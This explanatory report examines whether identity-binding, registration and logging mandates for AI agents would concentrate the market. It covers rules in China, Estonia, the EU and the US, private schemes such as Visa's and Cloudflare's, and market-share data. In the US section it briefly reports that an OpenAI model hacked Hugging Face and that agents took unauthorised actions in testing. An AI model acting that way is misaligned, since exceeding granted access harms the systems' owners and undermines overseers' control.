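# Do identity and logging mandates for AI agents concentrate the market, and would that be safer?

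## AI agents, accountability infrastructure and market concentration

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code, with limited supervision. The agent provider is the firm or person that offers or runs the agent, whether or not they also built the underlying model. Agents already account for 80% of all tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach hundreds of AI models, according to *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2026).

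When a person buys something or sends a threat, someone can usually be held legally responsible. This is harder with AI agents, which have no legal standing and can run as thousands of copies at once. Governments have therefore begun to write rules requiring that agents be tied to a legal person and registered, and that their actions be recorded. Some of the cost of compliance is the same for a start-up as for a large company, so the rules may favour large providers, as anti-money-laundering rules seem to have done among banks.

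Accountability infrastructure here means the shared systems that tie an AI agent's actions to someone answerable for them. Most of the vocabulary comes from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which compares these systems to the licence plates and registries that link cars to drivers.

### One purchase, from instruction to shop

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy running shoes for no more than $120 including delivery, with a right to return them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides such a purchase into intent, authorisation, payment and fulfilment. Different companies can handle these stages at different times, so every step can be valid while the purchase as a whole departs from what the user authorised. The paper reports 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies in four payment protocols now in use.

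Identity binding would happen before the agent does any shopping. Chan and colleagues define it as authenticating a legal identity, then linking that identity to an agent or to its actions. Here the provider might check the user's passport when the account opens and store the link. The user's name need not become public. A shop might learn only that the agent is linked to a real person, while a trusted intermediary holds the name and releases it in a dispute, much as internet providers share subscriber details in criminal investigations.

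Next, the user's instruction can become a signed record. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns the user's request into an Intent Mandate. When the user approves the particular shoes, they sign a Cart Mandate. If the user has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase matches the user's conditions precisely. Credentials tie both mandates to the user's identity.

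Then the agent contacts the shop's server, and the shop wants to identify it. An agent ID is, at minimum, a unique identifier for one running instance of an agent. The instance matters because the same software serves many users and can behave differently for each. The ID can also carry certificates, which are checkable claims about the agent, such as what tools it can use or how much autonomy its user has granted. An identity issuer grants, checks and revokes IDs or certificates.

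Visa already does this job for shopping agents. VentureBeat reported that Visa vets agents and gives each approved one its own key for signing requests. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the merchant's server rebuilds the signed text from the request's attributes and checks the signature against the agent's public key. The shop learns from a match that an approved agent sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether $120 was the limit.

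A registry check would show whether the ID is still valid, since the issuer may have revoked it. This is the least settled part of the design. Chan and colleagues list as an open research question whether a registry of certain agent IDs should exist. In practice, a merchant has to get the public key from somewhere, and whoever keeps the list of valid keys is running something close to a registry.

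The last element is the activity log, the stored record of what the agent received and did. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a study of merchant websites, opens with a hotel case in which a resort's page lists a nightly rate without mentioning tax. If the agent books and the bill exceeds the budget, the only record of what the page showed is the agent's own. So the agent provider may hold the best evidence in a dispute to which it could well be a party.

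| Record | Who would hold it | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Agent provider, or an intermediary | The holder; a court or investigator with the authority to ask |
| Agent ID | Issuer, with a copy in each request | Any shop or other agent that receives the request |
| Certificate | Issuer, with a copy attached to the ID | The same parties, who can check it against the issuer |
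| Registry entry | Whoever runs the registry | Shops that query it; the public, if the rules allow |
| Activity log | Agent provider (nearly everything); shop (its own part) | Each holder; regulators only where a rule gives them access |

The last row follows *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The party that runs an agent can see all its inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to store them for privacy reasons, whereas a shop sees only the requests it receives. If victims report a scam, a regulator could take the agent ID from the transaction and ask the provider to investigate or shut the agent down.

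All of this assumes that the provider is someone other than the user. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report* that people can use and modify such models without any oversight from the original developer. Someone who runs an agent at home on an open-weight model is their own provider and holds the only full log.

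### Four layers of the market

Four kinds of firm are involved. Model makers train the AI models. Agent providers turn models into agents and sell or run them. Identity issuers vouch for agents. Platforms, meaning shops, websites and the network companies that protect them, admit or refuse agents. One company can play several of these roles. For example, Anthropic trains the Claude models and sells a coding agent, Claude Code, and Google trains Gemini and wrote AP2.

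Concentration in the market for AI agents needs to be assessed layer by layer, because one layer can concentrate while another stays open. A thousand small agent providers could rent their model from the same maker and carry certificates from the same issuer. The market would look competitive by number of providers, but a price rise by the model maker or a policy change at the issuer would affect all of them at once.

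Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share.

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with 25% each score 4 × 625 = 2,500, a monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred firms with 1% each score 100. Squaring lets the largest firms dominate the total, so a market with one very large firm and many small ones scores high. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The 2010 guidelines set that threshold at 2,500, so a market of four equal firms was exactly at the old threshold and is well above the new one.

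### How concentrated each layer already is

Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on model APIs in 2026, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. These shares give an HHI between 4,067 and 4,092, depending on how the remaining 5% is divided. The firm's 2025 shares (40%, 27% and 21%) give an HHI between 2,770 and 2,914, so the index rose by more than 1,100 points in a year.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution about which firm it puts in the lead. This matters less for concentration, because an investor in a rival also found that one firm has more than half of spending. An older survey by a16z, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI, gave OpenAI about 56% of large firms' spending on models. That share alone adds about 3,136 (56 squared) to the sum of squared market shares used to measure concentration.

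A concentration index based on usage would probably be lower than one based on spending. In Menlo's figures, open-weight models account for 4% of spending but 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier. Because these models are cheap, spending understates how much they are used.

**Agent providers.** The best data cover coding. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies split 70% of that market and that one of them holds the majority. If the leader has at least 50%, the two contribute at least 2,900 to the index. (Menlo also puts coding at $34 billion, with $24 billion going to the AI labs' own agents, so these are probably the same measurement.) Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), with data to 1 December, counts 225.8 million commits and pull requests that it can attribute to an agent on public GitHub, the main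 site for sharing code. Claude Code produced 83% of them and the top three agents 94%. These shares are extreme, but they are rough because the units differ from agent to agent and the data exclude code that companies keep private.

Menlo finds that established software companies have 91% of AI application spending in IT and 68% in human resources, compared with 4% in coding. Within coding, spending on agents from firms other than the labs still grew 2.9 times in the year, to $10 billion, but the labs' share rose because their own sales grew 24-fold.

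Many businesses also buy from more than one AI supplier. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, uses payments data from the finance company Ramp and finds that in October 44.8% of businesses using Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for any AI. These shares overlap, so they can't be used to calculate a meaningful HHI, but they imply that at least half of the businesses that buy AI pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. The share for SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, rose from about 4% to 6.3% in a single month. A firm that already pays two suppliers can presumably switch between them more easily than a bank customer can move a mortgage.

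There seem to be no published market shares for issuers of AI agent identities, and there is hardly a market yet. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identity and 45.6% let agents share access keys. Several vendors sell identity products for agents, but their credentials are incompatible. The market is open for now, but it could tip towards a dominant issuer because an ID is useful only if others recognise it. As Chan and colleagues warn, this gives issuers with large existing networks an advantage over smaller ones with better designs, and a dominant issuer could gain by refusing to recognise its rivals' IDs.

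**Platforms.** There are many shops, and nobody has computed their market shares as gatekeepers. Researchers have instead measured how often sites refuse agents. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues visited 555 merchant sites with clients that identified themselves as automated, and the clients could not read the home page at 105 of them (18.9%). The rate was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail and 43% for the 35 travel sites. In November 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, the newsletter of Rike and Buchanan (2026), ran a headline that United Airlines, eBay and others had moved to block AI agents.

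Some of these hundreds of decisions are separate, but one company's default can decide the matter for many sites. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also note that one large network now blocks bots it classifies as agents from ad-carrying pages of new domains by default. The law is unsettled too. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court vacated an injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent whose developer had chosen not to identify it as an agent.

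### Causes that have nothing to do with compliance

Mandates aren't needed to explain any of the concentration described above. The most obvious cause is the cost of computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and that spending was growing fourfold a year. Few firms can raise that much. Still, Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, so the leaders have not cornered the supply of chips.

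Distribution also favors large providers. Anthropic sells partly through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google and shares revenue with them, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. A business that already has a cloud contract can add a model to it, but small agent providers lack this sales channel.

The case that data concentrates the market is more speculative. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a feedback loop in which agents generate training data as they work, the data improve the agents, and the firm copies the improvement to every agent it runs. If that loop is strong, the cost of each additional task falls as the firm grows, and the leading firm extends its lead. They present this as a possibility for economists to study, and caution that a large firm need not have market power and that market power need not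 harm consumers.

All three causes make it harder to isolate the effect of a mandate. If the HHI among agent providers rises in the year after a logging rule takes effect, the rule may have contributed little to the increase.

### Fixed and variable compliance cost

Whether mandates affect market concentration depends on how compliance costs change with a firm's size. A fixed cost stays the same however large the firm is. For example, an agent provider has to build software that logs activity in the regulator's prescribed format only once, whether it has a hundred users or a hundred million. A variable cost grows with the business, like the fee for checking each new user's identity.

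Compliance costs F/n + v per user, where F is the fixed cost, v is the variable cost per user and n is the number of users. If, for illustration, a logging system costs $500,000 to build and each user needs one $1 identity check, a provider with 10,000 users pays $51 per user, while one with 10 million pays $1.05. If they sell similar agents at similar prices, the small provider has to cover about $50 more per user than its rival. If the logging system cost only $5,000, the gap would be about 50 cents and would matter little. The argument that mandates concentrate the market therefore depends heavily on the size of F, and on whether each provider must pay it alone or can rent the system.

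The effect on concentration also depends on which part of the market a law regulates. A logging duty on agent providers doesn't affect a model maker unless it also runs agents. A rule that accepts certificates only from a few approved issuers can concentrate the market for issuing them, even if every provider can easily afford a certificate.

### Two questions

Would identity and logging mandates concentrate the market for AI agents? Would a concentrated market be easier to oversee, or more prone to large failures?

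People who conclude that identity and logging mandates concentrate the market often assume they also know whether concentration is safer, usually in line with the view they already held. A critic of regulation shows that small providers will leave and assumes this is harmful, while a supporter may welcome their exit because it leaves fewer firms to inspect. Neither has shown whether a market with fewer firms is safer. That depends on how regulators treat large firms and how failures spread, and estimates of compliance costs don't measure either.

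Whether concentration is safer matters even if mandates do not cause it. Model making already has an HHI above 4,000 on Menlo's figures, and compute and distribution are enough to keep it high, so governments will have to decide how to oversee a concentrated layer even if mandates cost almost nothing. The effect of mandates on concentration can also differ by layer. Cheap, standard IDs might help small agent providers win customers who would otherwise trust only a well-known company, but leave all those providers dependent on one issuer.

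## Identity and logging rules in force or proposed

No government yet seems to require everyone who runs an AI agent to register it or tie it to a legal person. China has built the most extensive system for doing so, Estonia has a bill, the EU has logging duties that start in December 2027, and the US House has a bill under which compliance would be voluntary for most firms. The rules that providers must meet today to get access for their agents come mostly from private companies.

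Fixed costs burden small providers most, so the effect of each rule depends on who must do the work it requires and whether the duty applies once per firm, to every agent or to every action.

### China's policy document

On 8 May 2026 China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The state news agency Xinhua calls them guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). That description is fair, because the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China’s first policy framework for AI agents* contains no start date or penalties and mostly uses verbs such as "explore" and "encourage". Officials are to explore registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities and let people look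 up an agent's developer, interfaces and certificates, but companies are not required to register anything. Officials are also to explore ways of making agents' behaviour traceable in key settings, perhaps with blockchain.

The Opinions come closest to a mandate in how they sort agents by risk. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the sector's own regulator decide which uses to permit and can impose filing, testing and product recalls. They must follow existing laws and standards in doing so, so the legal force has to come from outside the Opinions. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, information reporting and the platforms' own rules. The Opinions also support mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, and a binding duty would probably appear there first. A law may follow too, since China Policy's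 *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster progress on AI legislation.

This approach eases requirements by sector, not by company size. Geopolitechs expects the cost of entering a market to rise with the risk of the setting, so a start-up selling a diagnostic agent to hospitals would face the same filing and testing as a large technology company, while a two-person firm selling a calendar agent would face very little.

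Narrower Chinese documents have followed, and most of them aren't binding either. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* records 1 July guidelines for organisations that deploy agents. The law firm Morrison Foerster classes them as practical guidance. Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) reports that the state-backed payment association issued a convention with a "know your agent" mechanism in August. The convention is an industry guideline, but the association wrote it under the central bank's guidance, so a payment company might hesitate to ignore it.

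The industry ministry's notice of 6 November on phones, tablets and wearables with pre-installed agents has more force. According to *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (赵, 2026), the ministry will refine the tests devices go through before they may connect to the network. Makers must put update plans for devices already in use through expert review and consultation before pushing the updates. App developers are to declare whether agents may operate their apps. Phones already need a network-access licence in China, so the ministry can enforce the notice by withholding one. The cost falls on device makers, which are already few and mostly large.

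### Identity codes for Chinese agents

In June, China also published GB/Z 185-2026, a set of technical standards for agent identity. Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the aim was a unified identity framework for all AI agents. Under the procedure described in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a registration service provider verifies each agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code, and issues credentials that the provider can later suspend or revoke. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

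The unified standards are not compulsory. The letters GB/Z mark a guiding document rather than a mandatory standard (GB), and *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes the series in those terms. At the first issuing ceremony in July, agents in key industries received a little over 2,000 codes, according to 每经网's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), which is a small number given China's volume of agents. The ministry expects the standards to make integration cheaper, which could help small providers if it happens. More than 70 "key enterprises" worked on the drafting.

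### China's national identity layer

A separate Chinese system does the actual identity binding. The main account of it is *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, by He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who have a stake in the system. Yifan He founded and runs Red Date Technology, which co-developed the platform and holds shares in the joint venture that operates it. The co-authors work for the State Information Center, CNNIC (the body that runs China's .cn domain names) and the national register of organisations. They disclose these ties and say that outsiders can't reproduce or inspect the system, so their description is first-hand but unchecked.

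For an individual, the system works as follows.

1. The person opens the State Information Center's app, which passes them to the online identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry. The service checks their face and confirms to the Center that the person is real. It sends a reference number and no name.
2. The Center gives the person a digital identifier. This happens once per person, however many agents they go on to run.
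3. The person installs a connector, a small program from the Center, on the computer or private cloud where their agents run. Each agent has its own pair of cryptographic keys. The person registers the agent's public key, and the Center issues a credential that ties the key to the person's identifier.
4. CNNIC gives the agent an address that looks like an email address, which other software can look up.
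5. When the agent calls a service that demands proof, the connector generates a fresh proof for that call. The service learns that a verified person stands behind the agent, but not who, and keeps the proof on file.

A company goes through the same steps, except that the Center checks it against the register of organisations and not with the police.

The police ministry therefore knows the name and the reference number but not the agent, while the State Information Center knows the reference number and the agent but not the name. To trace an agent, a legal authority has to compel the Center to disclose the reference number and then the ministry to match it to a name. A hacker or curious official with access to only one body's records could not link the agent to a name.

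The split protects people much less from the state, because both bodies belong to it. He and colleagues concede that an authority able to compel both can identify anyone. The system does not notify the person identified. Each body keeps its own log of requests, but nobody can combine the two logs into a full audit, because whoever did so would hold both halves. The Center can also cut off all of a person's agents at once without knowing who the person is. The Center's rules require a formal request from an authorised government agency, but nothing technical stops it from acting alone. He and colleagues say that questions such as who counts as authorised and how a person could appeal remain open.

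In this design, He and colleagues assume that agents run on equipment their owners control, so the owner goes through the identity check and links each agent. A provider that sells agent software to these owners has no customer passports to verify and no identity database to guard. Those tasks make KYC expensive for banks, so the design would probably burden small providers less than a rule requiring each provider to check its own users. The services that agents call would do more of the work, because they have to verify and store proofs.

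Checking each person only once weakens protection against fraud. A criminal can pay someone to pass the face check and then link any number of agents in that person's name. A correct trace would then lead to that person rather than the criminal. He and colleagues expect this to happen, since earlier real-name schemes all produced markets in verified accounts. In teams of agents, sub-agents that share a parent's connector also share its key, so an investigator can't tell from the record which of them acted.

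According to He and colleagues, binding is "voluntary under present law" and the system does not prohibit running an unlinked agent. Pressure to join would grow as more services refused agents without a credential, so the scheme could become nearly compulsory without a new law.

They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. Neither the State Information Center nor CNNIC seems to have announced one by early December, and there seems to be no published price for linking an agent. Even a small per-agent fee would matter, since a provider or user with ten thousand short-lived agents would pay it ten thousand times.

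Other Chinese issuers have already started. 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports that in October a research institute under the industry ministry began trial operation of its own agent identity network and opened it to outside applicants. Alibaba Cloud's *Agent Trust Service* is a joint scheme with CNNIC. Under the procedure in Alibaba Cloud's *Register your first agent*, a company selects an approved registrant, proves that it controls an internet domain by adding a record to it, and submits a key. CNNIC then issues an identity certificate for the key. This is routine for a software firm but a nuisance for a hobbyist who owns no domain. China therefore has several overlapping identity schemes, at least two of which involve CNNIC, and none is compulsory.

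### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's plan is simpler. On 12 November 2026 the cabinet approved a bill to amend the Public Information Act so that people can register a unique agent code, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). The code would link a person to software acting on their behalf, so online services could recognise that an AI is acting for someone. Each person could register one agent at first. Registration would be optional, and the bill still needs parliament's approval.

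The state would presumably run the register, since the Public Information Act governs public databases. Estonia already gives every resident a personal identification number and a digital ID, so the expensive part of identity binding, finding out who someone is, is already done. An agent code should therefore add little cost for the user and almost none for the agent's provider.

The limit of one agent per person deals with the hired-name problem that the Chinese system leaves open, because one person can't vouch for many agents. But it would be awkward for ordinary users. Someone who files taxes with one company's agent and shops with another's would have to choose which to register, and I guess most people would choose the better-known one.

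Security experts have also objected to the register. A code shows who an agent belongs to, but Teige points to the harder question of who authorised a given action.

### The EU's logging duties

Of these government measures, only the EU's AI Act is already law and contains a general logging duty, although the duty hasn't started. The duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, whether or not they are agents. It would apply to a recruitment agent that ranks candidates, but normally not to a shopping agent.

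Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on the business that uses the system. Authorities can request these logs. The provider must also register itself and each stand-alone high-risk system in a database that the European Commission runs. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as users.

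These rules were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts. Systems on the market before the start date are exempt from most of the duties until their design changes significantly. That helps companies already selling these systems, although a provider that rebuilds its agent every few months won't keep the exemption for long.

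Small firms get relief from the paperwork around the logs. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation, get priority access to regulators' test environments, and pay lower fees if an outside body has to assess their system. Fines for breaching these duties are capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher figure applying to large firms and the lower to small ones. A start-up with €10 million in turnover would risk at most €300,000, and a company with €10 billion at most €300 million.

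Small firms get no exemption from logging itself, so if a logging system is expensive to build, the relief misses the main fixed cost.

The EU database registers products, while the Chinese schemes register individual agents. A provider that sells one recruitment agent to a thousand employers makes one entry in the EU database. Under the Chinese identity layer, each employer would link each of its own agents. The provider's cost under the Act therefore barely grows with its number of customers. The Act also doesn't provide full identity binding, since the database records who made a system and there is no general requirement that logs name the person an agent was acting for.

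### The United States

In September 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It came after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and after other testing incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions. According to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, a year from enactment to publish standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would cover how to verify what agents do, test them, and generate tamper-proof logs of their actions. Organisations that deploy agents would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of all their agents.

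The organisations that use agents would do the work, not the providers that sell them, although customers would presumably ask their providers to supply the logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal civilian agencies would have to apply them in their security programmes, and the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Each organisation would keep its own inventory at its own expense, so there would be no public register.

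Sabin notes that AI bills have made little progress in Congress this session, so the bill seems unlikely to pass. Its supporters include GoDaddy, which sells domain names, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, all of which could plausibly sell products that help customers comply. A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner would have independent bodies vet agent vendors.

NIST has begun work on standards for AI agents without waiting for Congress. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme, run by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to help agents work securely for their users and with one another. NIST intends industry to lead the standards. In February 2026, another part of the agency published a concept paper for comment on how organisations could identify agents, control their access and audit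 their actions. Neither effort is binding. But if the House bill passed, or if large customers started writing NIST's standards into their contracts, the detailed requirements would come from this work and would largely determine how much a small provider has to build.

### Private rules that act like mandates

Websites can block any agent they choose, and many already do, so agent providers have to satisfy whoever controls access. These requirements aren't law, but for a provider whose agents book travel or buy shoes, being blocked is about as bad as breaking a law.

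The cheapest of these rules requires a signature on each request. The scheme, Web Bot Auth, works much like Visa's, except that the provider creates its own keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its website. The site its agent visits, or the network company protecting that site, can fetch the key there. Cloudflare, which protects about a fifth of all websites by its own count, supports the scheme and keeps a list of agents it recognises. A competent developer could probably set up the signatures in a few days, so the cost is unlikely to drive anyone out of the market. Cloudflare's discretion matters more, because it decides who goes on its list, and a small provider that it rejects has no regulator to appeal to.

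This kind of signature shows that a request came from whoever controls a certain domain, but it doesn't identify the user. Biometric Update's *Age of agentics prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes two newer protocols meant to fill that gap. Proof's x401 lets an online service request the identity of whoever authorised an agent's actions, and it works with credentials from any issuer. Trinsic's LCP needs only a web server and is free to use under an open-source licence. Both companies sell identity services, but Trinsic plans to hand LCP to a neutral foundation. If shops accepted credentials from any issuer, it would be harder for one issuer to dominate.

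Card networks have more leverage, because a shopping agent is of little use if it can't pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay, like Visa's scheme, admits only agents that have passed its checks, and it replaces the customer's card number with a token tied to the agent. Each network runs its own register. A provider that wants to serve most shoppers will want to be in both, so it goes through two approvals, and the costs of these are mostly fixed.

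Certification is the most demanding of the private rules. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. An outside auditor checks the provider against requirements on security, reliability and accountability, including logging what the agent does. The provider pays for the certificate, which lasts a year and requires technical tests at least every quarter. Certification is voluntary, but a provider without it may lose a sale if a corporate customer asks for the certificate, as many already ask for security audits.

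### Duties per firm, per agent and per action

Duties that apply to each action also carry a fixed cost, because someone must first build the signing or logging system. In the table, "firm" includes individuals who run agents, and "agent" means a whole product under the EU Act and AIUC-1.

| Rule | Per firm | Per agent | Per action | Binds today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Implementation Opinions | Self-assessment for low-risk uses | Filing and testing in sensitive sectors, where other rules require it | None yet | No |
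| China: GB/Z 185 identity codes | None | Verification, code and credentials | Mutual authentication before agents interact | No |
| China: national identity layer | One identity check | Registration of a key; CNNIC address | Proof for each call to a service that demands one | No, voluntary |
| China: notice on phones and other devices | None | Tests before network access; review of updates | None | Through device licences |
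| Estonia: agent code | None | One code, with one agent per individual at first | None | No, awaiting parliament |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Registration of the provider | Documentation, assessment and registration | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | From 2 December 2027 |
| US: Stop Rogue AI Act | Inventory of agents | Entry in the inventory | Tamper-proof log | No, a bill, and voluntary for most |
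| Web Bot Auth | Published key | None | Signature on each request | Where a site demands it |
| Card networks' schemes | Enrolment with each network | Approval | Signature or token for each purchase | For agents that use the scheme |
| AIUC-1 | Annual audit | Tests at least every quarter | Activity logs | Where a customer demands it |

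## The case that mandates entrench large providers

More than 930 organisations and individuals answered NIST's call for advice on securing AI agents, which closed on 9 March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The detailed replies were mostly about threats and controls, but a few small firms wrote about who could afford to comply. ACT | The App Association (2026), a trade body for small software developers, told NIST that its members face high fixed costs and have no compliance staff. It asked the agency not to create "a compliance regime that only the largest firms can meet".

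Consensys' *AI Agents Are Handling Real Money* (2026) makes the same complaint for open-source developers. Consensys, which makes the MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet, argues that if NIST writes its standards without these developers, only large platforms that own every layer of the system will be able to comply. The standards it recommends include its own MetaMask tools. Civil liberties groups worry more about access to the web, and some economists worry about who designs the standard.

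Most of these critics want some rules. ACT wants clear guidance from NIST because uncertainty is costly for small firms. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) fear that agents controlled by the big search, messaging and shopping companies will entrench those companies, and call for open standards and market regulation. So the dispute is largely about how to design mandates, and above all about the fixed cost that each design imposes.

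### Fixed costs in a market anyone can enter

Cournot competition with free entry, a textbook model, shows why fixed costs matter so much. In this model, firms sell very similar agents, each firm decides how much to sell, and anyone can start another firm. The price is P = a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity sold, a is the highest price anyone would pay, and b is how much the price falls for each extra unit sold. Every firm pays c per unit plus a fixed cost F.

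1. A firm that sells q units earns (P − c)q − F. One more unit brings in P − c, but it also lowers the price by b on the q units the firm already sells. The firm therefore expands until P − c = bq.
2. With n equal firms, Q = nq. (Here n counts firms, not users.) Substituting gives q = (a − c)/(b(n + 1)), and a margin on each unit of P − c = (a − c)/(n + 1).
3. Before fixed costs, each firm earns margin times quantity, or (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²). New firms enter as long as this exceeds F, and entry stops when the two are equal.

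Solving for n gives the number of firms the market can support:

n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

Because the firms are the same size, the HHI is 10,000/n. If a − c = 10, b = 1 and F = 1, the market supports nine firms. Each sells one unit at a margin of 1, which just covers its fixed cost. A mandate could either raise F to 4 or leave F unchanged and add 1 to the cost of each unit.

| | Firms | HHI | Price above original unit cost | Total sold |
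|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 9 | 1,111 | 1 | 9 |
| Fixed cost rises from 1 to 4 | 4 | 2,500 | 2 | 8 |
| Unit cost rises by 1 | 8 | 1,250 | 2 | 8 |

Users pay the same price and buy the same amount under both mandates. But the mandate that adds a fixed cost removes five of the nine firms and takes the market well past the US threshold for high concentration, while the one that adds a unit cost removes one firm. A regulator who checked only the mandate's effect on prices would miss this difference.

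The number of firms falls slowly as F rises because the formula uses the square root of F. F has to quadruple to halve n + 1, and a 10% rise in F reduces the number of firms only from nine to about eight and a half. The effect depends on the size of the new cost compared with the fixed costs that firms already had.

### Shops that admit only certified providers

A mandate can also favour large providers when certification is free, if shops and banks turn away agents that lack it. *Visibility into AI Agents*, which itself explores how agent IDs and logs could work, contains an early version of this warning. It discusses ways to reach people who run their own agents and so have no provider to regulate. One option is for banks, websites and other services to refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer (a deployer is a firm that runs agents for users).

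They warn that if most useful services accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would "face strong pressure to use agents from such deployers", even if those agents didn't suit them. A certified deployer might log far more than it needed to, or not support a user's language. Government demands or regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of its own regulator, could make such practices worse. If the deployer market were already concentrated, everyone would depend even more on a few firms.

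The paper warns that this could happen but offers no evidence on how likely it is. In the model's terms, a refusal lowers demand for one firm's agent but not for its rivals' agents. An agent that half of all shops turn away is worth less to its user, however little it cost to build.

The paper also proposes remedies. An independent body could certify identifiers for free, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt does for the certificates that secure websites. Regulators could require identifiers only for risky services, such as platforms that handle pathogens, or only from businesses above a certain size. Courts could treat using an identifier as a point in the user's favour when deciding liability, so that nobody would have to be shut out for lacking one.

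Amazon's conditions of use already require agents to identify themselves, according to Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, which the blog Educated Guesswork quotes. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet browser presented its agent as an ordinary customer using Google Chrome. Amazon won an injunction, but an appeals court vacated it in August 2026. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the court reasoned that the user, with the tool's help, is the one who accesses Amazon, so Perplexity probably did not break the federal anti-hacking law. The institute and the ACLU, both civil liberties groups, had filed a brief opposing Amazon's reading of that law.

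The ruling gives unidentified agents only limited help. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) points out that the decision depended on how Comet in particular worked, and that platforms can still sue over contract, tort or intellectual property. Amazon's conditions of use look like an obvious basis for a contract claim. The ruling also doesn't seem to require any shop to let agents in.

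Web Bot Auth, a signature scheme that Cloudflare proposed, would let sites identify bots cryptographically. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) fears that sites will then admit only approved bots and charge for approval, which researchers, archivists and start-ups could not afford. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* predicted a similar split in July 2025, with large companies buying access and small ones losing it. A paid deal with each important site is mostly a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue.

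The counterargument is that small agents were worse off before signatures. Meunier (2025) explains in *Web bot auth Glossary* that an agent could already prove who it was by sending traffic from its own block of internet addresses, but these blocks are expensive and take specialist knowledge to set up. It could also agree a secret with every site it visited, which is impractical beyond a few partners. A signature takes far less money and effort than either. That doesn't answer EFF's objection, which is to what sites will do with the signatures.

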